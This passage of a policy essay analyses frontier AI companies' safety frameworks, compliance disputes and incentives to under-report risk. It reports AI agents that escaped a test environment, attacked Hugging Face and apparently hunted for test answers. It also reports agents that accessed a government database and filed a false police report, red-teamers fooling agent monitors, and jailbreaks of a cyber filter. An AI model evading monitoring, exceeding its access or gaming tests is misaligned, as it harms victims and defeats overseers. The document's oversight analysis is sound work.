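None of these experiments used a safety framework, and most of the evidence is about people reading "if" as "only if". When a company writes "we will deploy only if the safeguards are in place", readers have to make the opposite inference, from "only if" to "if", to take it as permission to deploy once the safeguards are in place. The lawn experiment doesn't measure how many would. Regulators and lawyers may also read more carefully than paid volunteers on a website. The evidence makes it plausible that ordinary readers would take a restriction as permission, but no one has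 shown how often this happens with real frameworks.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

Some companies write the permission down themselves, so readers don't always have to infer it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains both permissions and restrictions, as do Meta's framework (2025) and its replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Anthropic's policies have relied more on restrictions, although the 2026 version has far fewer of them. The table sorts the sentences that bear most directly on whether a model is released.

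| Framework | Operative wording | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | No deployment of models at the third safety level "until thorough red-teaming finds no risk of catastrophe" | Restriction |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | No training or deployment of catastrophically dangerous models "unless we have implemented safety and security measures" | Restriction |
| Anthropic, July 2026, main text | Safety goals are "not hard commitments but rather public goals" | Neither |
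| Anthropic, July 2026, appendix | Delay "as needed" in two situations that depend on competitors | Restriction, but only in those situations |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | External deployments "take place only after" an internal body accepts the remaining risk | Restriction |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | The remaining risk "will be deemed" acceptable if the company judges its protections adequate | Licence |
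| Meta, February 2025 | "Stop development" at critical risk, "Do not release" at high risk | Restriction |
| Meta, February 2025 | "Release" at moderate risk | Licence |
| Meta, April 2026 | "Proceed with deployment" of a high-risk model "only if" validated safeguards reduce the risk | Restriction |
| Meta, April 2026 | "we would deploy or develop the model when safeguards are defined, implemented, and validated" | Licence |

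Anthropic's first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely copied from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Red-teaming, in the sentence quoted above, means having experts try to get dangerous behaviour out of the model. Anthropic also promised to pause or delay whenever its ability to build stronger models got ahead of its safety procedures. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which Anthropic wrote in response to the British government's support for such policies, described this promise as perhaps the most notable part of the policy. But the 2023 policy also gave its goal as "not to prohibit development of these models" but to make their use safe. Readers could therefore quote the policy as evidence that it was a brake or a route to deployment. The operative sentences supported the first reading, because none of them committed Anthropic to release a model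 that passed.

The main text of the July 2026 policy is harder to classify. It contains recommendations for the whole industry, a plan for Anthropic itself, and a duty to publish regular Risk Reports. In each report, Anthropic must say whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks and, if so, why. This duty applies to the explanation, not to the release itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about deployment. The board and a separate trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparisons with competitors' models.

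Two restrictions remain in the appendix. Both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate AI research or speed it up dramatically. Under the first, if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. Under the second, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good. The company admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition holds, so these restrictions could apply without anyone being sure that they do.

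In the same appendix, Anthropic tries to prevent conditional perfection. It states that its commitments don't rule out caution in other circumstances, and that it would strongly consider pausing even in cases they don't cover. It added a point of this kind in April 2026, in a set of changes that it called mostly clarifications. Anthropic evidently thought some readers needed to be told that a promise to delay in two situations doesn't logically imply a promise to go ahead in all others.

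Google DeepMind comes closest to a rule that openly both restricts and permits deployment. Its framework sets capability thresholds called "critical capability levels". If a model reaches one of the levels for misuse, the company can release it only after the "appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. One of the framework's conditions for acceptable risk is that Google DeepMind judges its safeguards to have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, which is close to circular. The framework lists factors for this judgment, such as how well the safeguards work and how widely the company will deploy the model, but it gives no figure that would settle the matter.

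One of these considerations is what other companies have released. If rival models are just as capable and have few protections, Google DeepMind's model probably adds little to the existing risk. A competitor's weak protections can therefore help Google DeepMind meet the condition. In 2023 Anthropic had explicitly excluded this argument from its safety levels, on the grounds that other companies' dangerous models didn't make its own acceptable. The same model could therefore pass Google DeepMind's restriction but fail Anthropic's.

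Meta's 2025 and 2026 versions set much the same requirement for high-risk models, but the 2025 label reads as a prohibition and the 2026 label as a permission. In the 2025 table, the label was "Do not release", and the accompanying measure was to reduce the risk to a moderate level. The 2026 label is "Deploy with mitigations", and the text beneath it allows deployment only if safeguards reduce the risk to that of a moderate or lower-risk model. Meta also redrew the boundaries between its levels, so the two rows don't cover exactly the same models.

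The wording for critical risk changed in the same direction, from "Stop development" to "Develop with Mitigations". Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the new version and described it as "significantly updated and more rigorous". The new version is more demanding in some respects, since it now covers loss of control over AI as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Meta also notes beside the lowest risk level that final deployment decisions may depend on other factors, so even the label "Deploy" does not fully authorise release.

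None of these companies has promised to release a model as soon as the safeguards are ready. A licence means only that the model is acceptable as far as severe risks are concerned. A company could still withhold it because it was too expensive to run or gave bad medical advice. The worry is therefore only that licences could weaken objections based on severe risks that the framework handles badly or doesn't mention.

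### How firmly does OpenAI's framework bind OpenAI?

Sorting sentences by their logic doesn't reveal who can set them aside. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined who can do so under OpenAI's April 2025 framework. They borrowed a method from the study of affordances, the uses an object makes available to people. A football, for instance, affords a game only to someone who has found it, can play, and lives among others who want to play.

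The researchers treated the framework as an object of this kind and graded how strongly its text pushes people towards or away from an action. The strongest grades, "demand" and "refuse", leave people no choice. "Request", "encourage" and "discourage" are weaker, and "allow" is neutral. They applied the grades to three groups: OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone he designates); the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI staff that recommends safeguards; and the board's Safety and Security Committee. To see which dangers the framework covers, they compared it with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the research literature into 24 categories.

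Coggins and colleagues found no demands. The text requests systematic testing for three kinds of ability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. These partly cover only three of the repository's 24 categories. The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards when a model reaches the levels that OpenAI calls High or Critical, but the leadership can reject its advice or decide without consulting it. The board committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Coggins and colleagues grade this arrangement as a request for oversight. In their tables, the only action graded "refuse" is an attempt by the safety group to block the leadership.

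Below the High level, the framework in effect permits deployment, since the safety group may conclude that a model hasn't reached High and recommend nothing further. OpenAI also dropped the labels "low" and "medium", explaining that they had played no operational part in its work. Coggins and colleagues conclude that the framework "encourages" the deployment of models with a medium ability to enable severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They point out that OpenAI had released o1 after rating it medium for biological and chemical risks and for persuasion. "Allows" seems fairer than "encourages", because dropping a label doesn't urge anyone to release a model, but they are right that no extra safeguard blocked release.

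The result in the paper's title is less informative than it sounds. Coggins and colleagues find no demands in the framework partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". No PDF can force anyone to do anything, so by this standard even the strictest voluntary rule would demand nothing, including the imaginary company's promise to release nothing until its filter had blocked 99 percent of dangerous requests. The standard therefore can't be used to choose between the best voluntary rule and the worst.

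The findings about who can overrule whom are more useful, because companies could write these provisions differently. An independent body with the power to stop a release would change the grades for all three groups. The paper's criticism of the existing oversight is weaker where it argues that the board committee lacks independence because the chief executive co-leads it. The evidence for this is OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee's founding, which can't establish who led it when the framework came out in 2025.

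Coggins and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only one version of one company's framework and didn't systematically examine how it interacts with laws and politics. The second limit matters because a court or a regulator might hold a company to a promise that its own chief executive could ignore. They also compared the text with a list of possible risks, not with OpenAI's behaviour. A study of wording can't show how closely a company follows its rules, whether those rules are weak or strong.

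Insiders can overrule deployment rules at other companies besides OpenAI. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk makes the final deployment decision, and insiders usually make it at Anthropic too. The developer in the model can't overrule its own cap of C = 1, but it would gain from doing so. At S = 3, it expects a payoff of 1.43 under the rule and could get 1.54 by ignoring it. Just below S = 4, the payoffs are 1.56 and 1.89. The gain from ignoring the rule roughly triples as the safeguards improve, and is greatest just before the developer meets the condition. A rule that executives can set aside will hold only if breaking it hurts the company more than it helps, for example through resignations, lawsuits or lost trust, most of which depend on someone finding out.

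## Can outsiders check a written rule and show it was broken?

An outsider can show that a company broke its own rule only if the rule is transparent (the outsider knows what it says), checkable (the outsider can get the facts it refers to) and falsifiable (some facts would count as a breach). A rule can easily be transparent without being checkable or falsifiable. If a restaurant puts up a notice that reads "Our fridges stay below 5°C" but lets only staff see the thermometer, customers can't check the claim. If the restaurant next door promises "suitably cold" food and displays its fridge thermometer in the dining room, customers can check the temperature, but they can't show that the promise was broken, because the owner can call 9°C suitable.

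AI developers have published rules with both faults. Even so, outsiders have alleged several breaches since 2025, and Anthropic had already admitted some of its own.

### Lapses that Anthropic reported

In October 2024, a year after publishing its first policy, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and listed four shortfalls. It finished its latest round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It replaced the autonomy testing tasks specified in the policy without amending the policy, though the text could be read to require an amendment. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step, so they could have underestimated the model's abilities. In one area, Anthropic hadn't designed its tests to establish a safety margin that the policy mentioned.

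Anthropic judged that the risk was minimal in every case. It extended the testing interval to six months, because rushed tests are worse, and noted the problem of the missing margin in the new policy. In both cases, it changed the rule to fit what it had been doing. The explanations are reasonable, and a three-day delay hardly matters. But the tests were identifiably late only because the rule set a specific interval, and nobody would have reported a lapse if the policy had asked for "reasonably frequent" tests.

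Outsiders probably couldn't have found these lapses, because the evidence was in internal records. Employees are better placed to notice violations. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis of the February 2026 policy, reports that staff can report possible violations anonymously and that those with regular clearance can read the company's unredacted Risk Reports. A third party also checks annually whether Anthropic has kept its main procedural commitments.

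In the second of these Risk Reports, published in August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier, and it retroactively revised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to a security blogger's reading, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). This gap matters much more than a late test because classifiers are among the main safeguards against such misuse.

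The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had doubted risk reports would be useful, but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it didn't have to disclose. His praise depends on the company not silently leaving out the worst, which readers can't check from the report, however frank the rest of it is.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

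The best-documented allegation of a breach concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, the level at which a model could remove existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. The company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but couldn't rule it out.

If a model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires stronger security, safeguards against misuse before the company releases the model to customers, and safeguards against misalignment before it uses the model internally on a large scale. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to an outside computer.

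The dispute is about the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), released with the model, describes a system that monitored OpenAI employees' use of the model. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring, because it ran after the fact, couldn't prevent harm well enough to satisfy the kind of safeguards report that internal deployment might require. OpenAI also said it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous. It had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It saw no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, but admitted that it had no robust test for it and was relying on substitutes.

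Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the group argued OpenAI couldn't show the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already led the rankings for completing tasks alone. The group also thought OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied and that its Safety Advisory Group had confirmed its judgment about autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found nothing ambiguous in the documents.

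Calvin's reading fits the published framework better, though OpenAI's has some support. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" does appear in the framework, but in the column describing the danger, next to the one listing safeguards. The line requiring misalignment safeguards has no such condition. It's plausible that whoever drafted the table intended OpenAI's narrower meaning.

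The evidence about autonomy was mixed. In the system card, OpenAI took the model's results in simulated cyberattacks as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours of work. But it solved none of the long, multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it.

The critics could make their case from what OpenAI had published, which included the rule, the model's rating and the weakness of its own monitoring. That left the two sides arguing over one phrase and one ability. If a company without a framework had released the same model with the same monitoring, critics would have had no written rule to cite. The allegation was precise, but it had limited effect. OpenAI promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions, and California's Attorney General's office told Nolan that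 it was committed to enforcing the law but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### Missing tiers and a late model card

The Midas Project made a simpler allegation in September 2026. In May, OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet the requirements of SB 53. OpenAI promised in it to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to rate each risk on a tier from one to three. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) found no tiers in the documentation for the three major releases that followed: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra.

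Anyone can check in a few minutes whether a system card contains the tiers. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It described its Preparedness Framework, under which it did publish assessments, as the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. This doesn't explain the missing tiers. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework also has no assessment for loss of control, so the omission was not just a difference in labels. OpenAI may still have assigned the tiers privately, in which case the dispute would be about whether it had promised to publish them.

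Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 but published the model card, a summary of the model's testing and limitations, about three weeks later. Critics, who later included some sixty British politicians, accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit. Google had called the March version an experimental release and maintained that it was keeping its commitments. Anyone could see that the card was missing, but the Seoul text set no deadline for one, so the critics had to argue about what counted as a release.

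### Checks from inside the companies

Outsiders can see when a tier is missing from a company's published rules, but they can't check whether its monitoring works or how well it protects a model's weights. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized OpenAI for previously declining to share security incidents. Since 2025, some developers have let outside evaluators see more.

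METR has done much of this work. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so the reviewers could see what the public would miss. In early 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with the unredacted text (METR, 2026). Anthropic then sent a revised version, and METR published a review of each version with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see how the assessment changed along with the report.

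METR followed the same procedure in May 2026 for Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe by automating AI research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected that the revised argument overlooked a possible large acceleration of research before AI could automate the work fully. It also questioned Anthropic's use of a survey, since METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

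Redaction is less of a problem if someone who has read the full text can confirm that the cuts hide nothing important. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The public has to trust METR on this, but METR has less reason than the companies to hide bad news.

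Some evaluators have also tested safeguards themselves. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have detected this almost immediately, so METR thought it would be very hard for the models of the time to do the same.

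OpenAI let two researchers, from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, run a similar test over three weeks. METR's October 2026 report, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, described several ways for an agent to escape monitoring. The researchers also found that when they began, the company wasn't monitoring reinforcement learning training runs, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every such run for its most capable models. Nobody could have discovered these gaps from the account of monitoring in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card. The gaps weren't necessarily breaches, though, because the researchers were testing how well a safeguard worked, and a company can comply with a rule that requires monitoring even if its monitoring works badly.

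The most important disagreement so far is about how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Doubling matters because Anthropic's policy sets a capability threshold at AI that would compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In November, METR reviewed the report and judged that Anthropic had understated the acceleration.

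METR's separate assessment that month, based on internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This makes the claim "not yet twice as fast" look much less secure, though it doesn't show that Anthropic had crossed its threshold, which concerns AI progress as a whole and uses an earlier baseline. An outsider with only the published report could hardly have produced METR's estimate.

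Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but the public learned METR's conclusion without most of the best reasons for it, and another expert who wanted to dispute the estimate would have little evidence to examine.

Both companies have since formalized this kind of access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as "embedded assessors", outside organizations that examine a company from within. They work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

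These terms are much better than relying on system cards. Assessors who find a breach can tell the public, even if they must withhold some of the proof. But they get this access only if the company agrees, and an assessor who depends on a company's cooperation may hesitate to accuse it. Anthropic's policy requires an external review only when a report on a "highly capable" model is significantly redacted, which Williams and Freund consider a narrow condition. Since April 2026, the trust that helps oversee Anthropic has also been able to request a review, and the company's choice of reviewer has required the trust's approval.

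### "Sufficiently minimized" and "strong argument"

Access doesn't help outsiders much if a rule is so vague that no evidence could show it was broken, and the most important sentences in these frameworks are often the vaguest. OpenAI won't deploy a model rated High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. The GPT-5.3-Codex system card includes enough test results to show how loosely that phrase can be applied.

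Testers hired to attack the model's main cyber filter spent 1,375 hours and found six universal jailbreaks, methods that got forbidden answers to each of six sample requests. The UK government's AI Security Institute developed its own in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries per request, that jailbreak worked on 78 percent of a test set supplied by OpenAI. On examples OpenAI had chosen to be difficult, the filter missed about 22 percent of the dangerous prompts and 11 percent of the dangerous answers.

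OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was sufficiently minimized. It argued that jailbreaks were hard to find, that it could still detect the accounts of people who used them, and that it would fix new ones quickly. This may have been the right decision, since the filter was only one of several safeguards and would presumably do better on ordinary traffic than on hand-picked hard cases. But a critic who thinks the results were terrible can't show that OpenAI broke its rule, because the rule sets no numerical threshold and leaves OpenAI to judge whether the results it published are good enough.

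The term "strong argument" in Anthropic's February 2026 policy raises the same difficulty. The policy recommends that developers of sufficiently capable models offer a strong argument that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Williams and Freund note that this is a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic will try to advance but doesn't promise to follow alone. The same standard also determines when Anthropic may end the delays it does promise in the policy's appendix, and insiders judge whether an argument meets it. Williams and Freund complain that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and will in effect be "grading its own homework".

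Vague wording can leave people unsure what a company promised. Many readers thought Anthropic's earlier policies firmly committed it to pause if it couldn't make its models safe. Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, describes those commitments as "implied", and Williams and Freund point out that an escape clause had always made them conditional. Others insist the promise was stronger than Anthropic now suggests. Readers who disagree about what the old rule required can't agree on whether Anthropic broke it or merely replaced it.

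Even a carefully drafted rule can be hard to check. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached a threshold for automating research, but admitted that ruling it out required judgments "more subjective than we would like". A precise number in the policy wouldn't have helped if nobody could measure the ability it referred to. Anthropic instead published the kind of sabotage report that METR went on to review.

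Some of the vagueness is avoidable, though. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' policies on 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices already found among the twelve would have scored 52 percent, so companies could write much better rules without waiting for better science. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, graded seven companies on 33 indicators of their conduct and policies. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. These grades help readers compare companies, but a high mark for a policy isn't evidence that the company follows it.

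The objection is therefore right about the most important promises, but outsiders can still show that some promises were broken, such as when a model card or a risk tier is missing. The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint went further, because it concerned a whole class of safeguards. But no one in these cases has shown that a company accepted more risk than its rule allowed, since the rules seldom state how much risk is acceptable. Even a vague requirement to give reasons has some value. Because Anthropic gave an argument for releasing its model, METR could publicly identify a possibility that the argument had missed, although this didn't prove a breach.

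### Finding out through leaks and lawsuits

Without a published rule, outsiders depend on accidents, journalists, employees and courts. For example, in July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and had probably been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

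Press reports of other incidents followed. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit by the fund and three other groups against five developers, relies heavily on such reports. The reported incidents include an attempt to hack a university's digital library, unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database, and a false report to the Philadelphia police, which ABC News attributed to an Anthropic model.

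The California Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued it in November. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The investigation obtained a total that no published document had contained and that no reader of OpenAI's frameworks could have worked out, which is a strong point in favour of legal powers.

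Even a subpoena may not get outsiders the information they need. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered one with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A court has not yet ruled on these allegations. A separate coalition of state attorneys general asked OpenAI to protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Employees may be the only people who can reveal an incident that has no outside victim.

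The frameworks OpenAI had published throughout this period didn't lead anyone to the attack, but what the company had put in writing affected the legal case. The California Attorney General alleges that it broke "its own internal policies" and misled the public by describing its monitoring as robust and its test environments as secure. If OpenAI had made no claims about its safeguards, the state could still have argued that the attack endangered the public, but it would have found it harder to argue that the company had deceived anyone.

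The evidence also arrived at very different times. The press reported the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex five days after the release, and the complaint didn't depend on anyone being harmed. California sued over the Hugging Face attack about four months after it happened, and the public might never have heard of the attack if the victim hadn't noticed it.

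## Do written rules distort the measurements that trigger them?

Before a deployment rule can take effect, someone, usually an employee of the developer, has to decide that a model has crossed a capability threshold or that a safeguard works well enough. If that decision would place a heavy burden on the company, the company has a reason not to make it, and the rule may then distort the information it depends on.

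Tacit risk compensation doesn't create this incentive. A company without a written rule may still fool itself about a model's danger because it wants to release the model, but admitting the danger has no automatic consequence.

### When a wrong measurement pays

Trammell's model illustrates the difference. As before, suppose the developer has promised not to raise C above 1 until safety work reaches S = 4, and that k = 1. The true value of S is 3, but only the developer can measure it.

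| Situation (true S = 3) | Capability chosen | Developer's expected payoff | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, correct measurement | 2 | 1.54 | 0.51 |
| No rule, developer believes S = 4 | 3 | 1.47 | 0.37 |
| Rule, correct measurement | 1 | 1.43 | 0.72 |
| Rule, developer knowingly reports S = 4 | 2 | 1.54 | 0.51 |
| Rule, developer believes S = 4 | 3 | 1.47 | 0.37 |

Without a rule, overestimating S lowers the developer's payoff from 1.54 to 1.47, so the developer has a reason to measure carefully. With the rule, measuring S accurately and reporting it honestly yields 1.43. The developer does better by lying about S, or even by sincerely overestimating it, which yields 1.47.

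The public is safer with the liar than with the believer, because the liar knows that S is 3 and stops at C = 2, as it would have done with no rule. The believer goes on to C = 3, and survival drops to 0.37. A written rule could therefore leave the public worse off than no rule if it encourages a false belief that the company wouldn't otherwise have held. Underestimating a model's abilities would have a similar effect to overestimating the safeguards.

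A company can also favour the convenient answer without stating anything false. Suppose the imaginary chatbot company thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its model could substantially help someone build a biological weapon. The company may well declare the threshold crossed if that means a month of extra work on the filter, but if it means a two-year halt, managers will want to be nearly certain first and will find good reasons to run another test. A company is likely to demand more evidence that the condition in an if-then commitment holds when the consequence is more severe.

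### Preparing for Anthropic's higher safety levels

Karnofsky has described this pressure from his experience working on Anthropic's policy. He began advising the company on the policy about a year after it was adopted, and joined full-time in January 2025 with the policy as his main work.

Anthropic wrote little in its old policy about the two highest AI Safety Levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5. According to Karnofsky, people generally took them to require protecting a model's weights even from government-backed thieves. By February 2026, the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the corresponding thresholds within two years. Karnofsky thought the company could plausibly have the protections ready in time only by pausing development, possibly for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that it amounted to a pause.

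Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky also thought it would have helped the public little, because he expected rivals to carry on. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track, but he doesn't think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls.

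Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, describe the same problem. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that its models had reached the higher thresholds, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. This could have given a misleading picture of the risk. The escape clause wouldn't have helped much, because it would have moved the distortion from the measurement of total risk to the measurement of marginal risk. A company that uses such a clause to keep deploying has an incentive to argue that its models add little to the existing danger, even when they add a lot.

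Companies can bend their standards for safeguards in the same way. Some Anthropic employees believed that the company's ASL-3 security standard required it to stop even technically sophisticated staff with authorised access from stealing the weights. Others thought the standard excluded such insiders. Karnofsky thought that meeting the first reading was unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic probably met the second even without some of the measures it had worked hardest on. A company that can meet only one reading of its own standard will be tempted to conclude that it intended that reading.

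A company can also move the threshold. Anthropic's old policy had two thresholds for automated research, and the lower one was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company had promised that on reaching it, it would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The February 2026 version kept only the higher threshold and dropped that promise, as Williams and Freund point out. In the same month, Anthropic admitted how subjective its judgment about Claude Opus 4.6 had been. That subjectivity could be a good reason to replace a threshold that nobody could measure, but the change also spared the company an increasingly awkward decision.

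Karnofsky led the rewrite, so he had a reason to describe the old policy unfavourably. But his account also makes Anthropic's past findings look less trustworthy, and the company wouldn't gain from inventing that. The account is good evidence that the pressure existed at one company, but it isn't evidence that the pressure changed any particular finding. It would be hard for anyone outside Anthropic to tell whether it did.

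### Acting without proof in May 2025

Anthropic had acted differently when its models approached the level below. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, which it intended for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. In an explanation quoted in a comment on the forum post *anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional" and said it had not yet determined whether the model had definitively passed the threshold.

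Anthropic acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. According to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high more than nine months later, despite considerable effort and a well-funded randomised trial. If anything, the company may have acted too early.

The burden of proof helps explain this. Anthropic applied the stronger protections because it couldn't rule the danger out, so uncertainty favoured caution. A developer that waits for proof of danger before acting can treat every inconclusive test as permission to continue.

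The consequences of the decision probably mattered just as much. ASL-3 was difficult but achievable, and Anthropic had classifiers it could deploy. It had to integrate them with its products, keep them cheap enough to run, and deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked, but it could release the model. At ASL-4, the same uncertainty might have meant stopping for years. The ASL-3 case is therefore compatible with Karnofsky's account, in which a company finds it easier to be cautious when the consequences are manageable.

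OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.3-Codex also fits this pattern. When the evidence on cybersecurity left room for doubt, OpenAI chose the cautious answer, and it had the safeguards ready. It didn't do the same for long-range autonomy, where the cautious answer would have required misalignment safeguards that it admitted it might not have. But OpenAI may simply have trusted its substitute tests for autonomy.

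Karnofsky uses "grey zone" for the period when companies can no longer show that risk is low but cannot yet convince others that it is high. He expects companies to spend a long time there. Incentives are most likely to matter in this period, because the evidence is compatible with both low and high risk.

### Banks that measured their own risk

Nobody has measured under-declaring by AI developers, but economists have measured something similar in banking. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Under an international reform that Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could use its own statistical models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital.

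In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) studied the effects of model-based rules on banks, using records of individual loans in Germany. Banks adopted the rules in stages, so the economists could compare loans under them with loans under the older, simpler rules. They found that banks systematically underreported risk under the model-based rules, and did so more when they had more to gain.

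An earlier version of the paper found that the banks' estimates fell short of actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, or five to ten defaults per 1,000 loans. Banks also charged higher interest on loans made under the model-based rules, which suggests that they knew the loans were riskier while reporting lower risk to regulators.

The direction of this result probably carries over to AI better than its size does. Banks and AI developers both measure their own risk and benefit from a low estimate. The bias appeared even though German supervisors had to approve the banks' models before the banks could use them for this purpose. Most AI developers don't need anyone's approval for their capability tests.

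A bank also saves a little capital each time it slightly lowers its risk estimate, whereas an AI developer gains from shading a result only when the model is near a threshold. Any distortion in AI should therefore be concentrated in close cases, where it could be large. Two other differences should discourage distortion in AI. A bank can hide small errors among thousands of loans, but a single decision about a famous model attracts attention from journalists, rivals and the company's own staff. AI companies also like to advertise how capable their models are, which gives them some reason not to understate those abilities, whereas banks rarely advertise how risky their loans are.

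The most important difference is that loans default regularly, so economists could compare the defaults with the predictions. AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, so a similar bias there could last much longer before anyone noticed.

### Reporting risk without an automatic penalty

Anthropic's remedy, in the third version of its policy, was to separate the description of a risk from the consequence of finding it. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and to discuss whether it has crossed the thresholds in its industry recommendations. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from rivals' models. None of these findings automatically stops a release.

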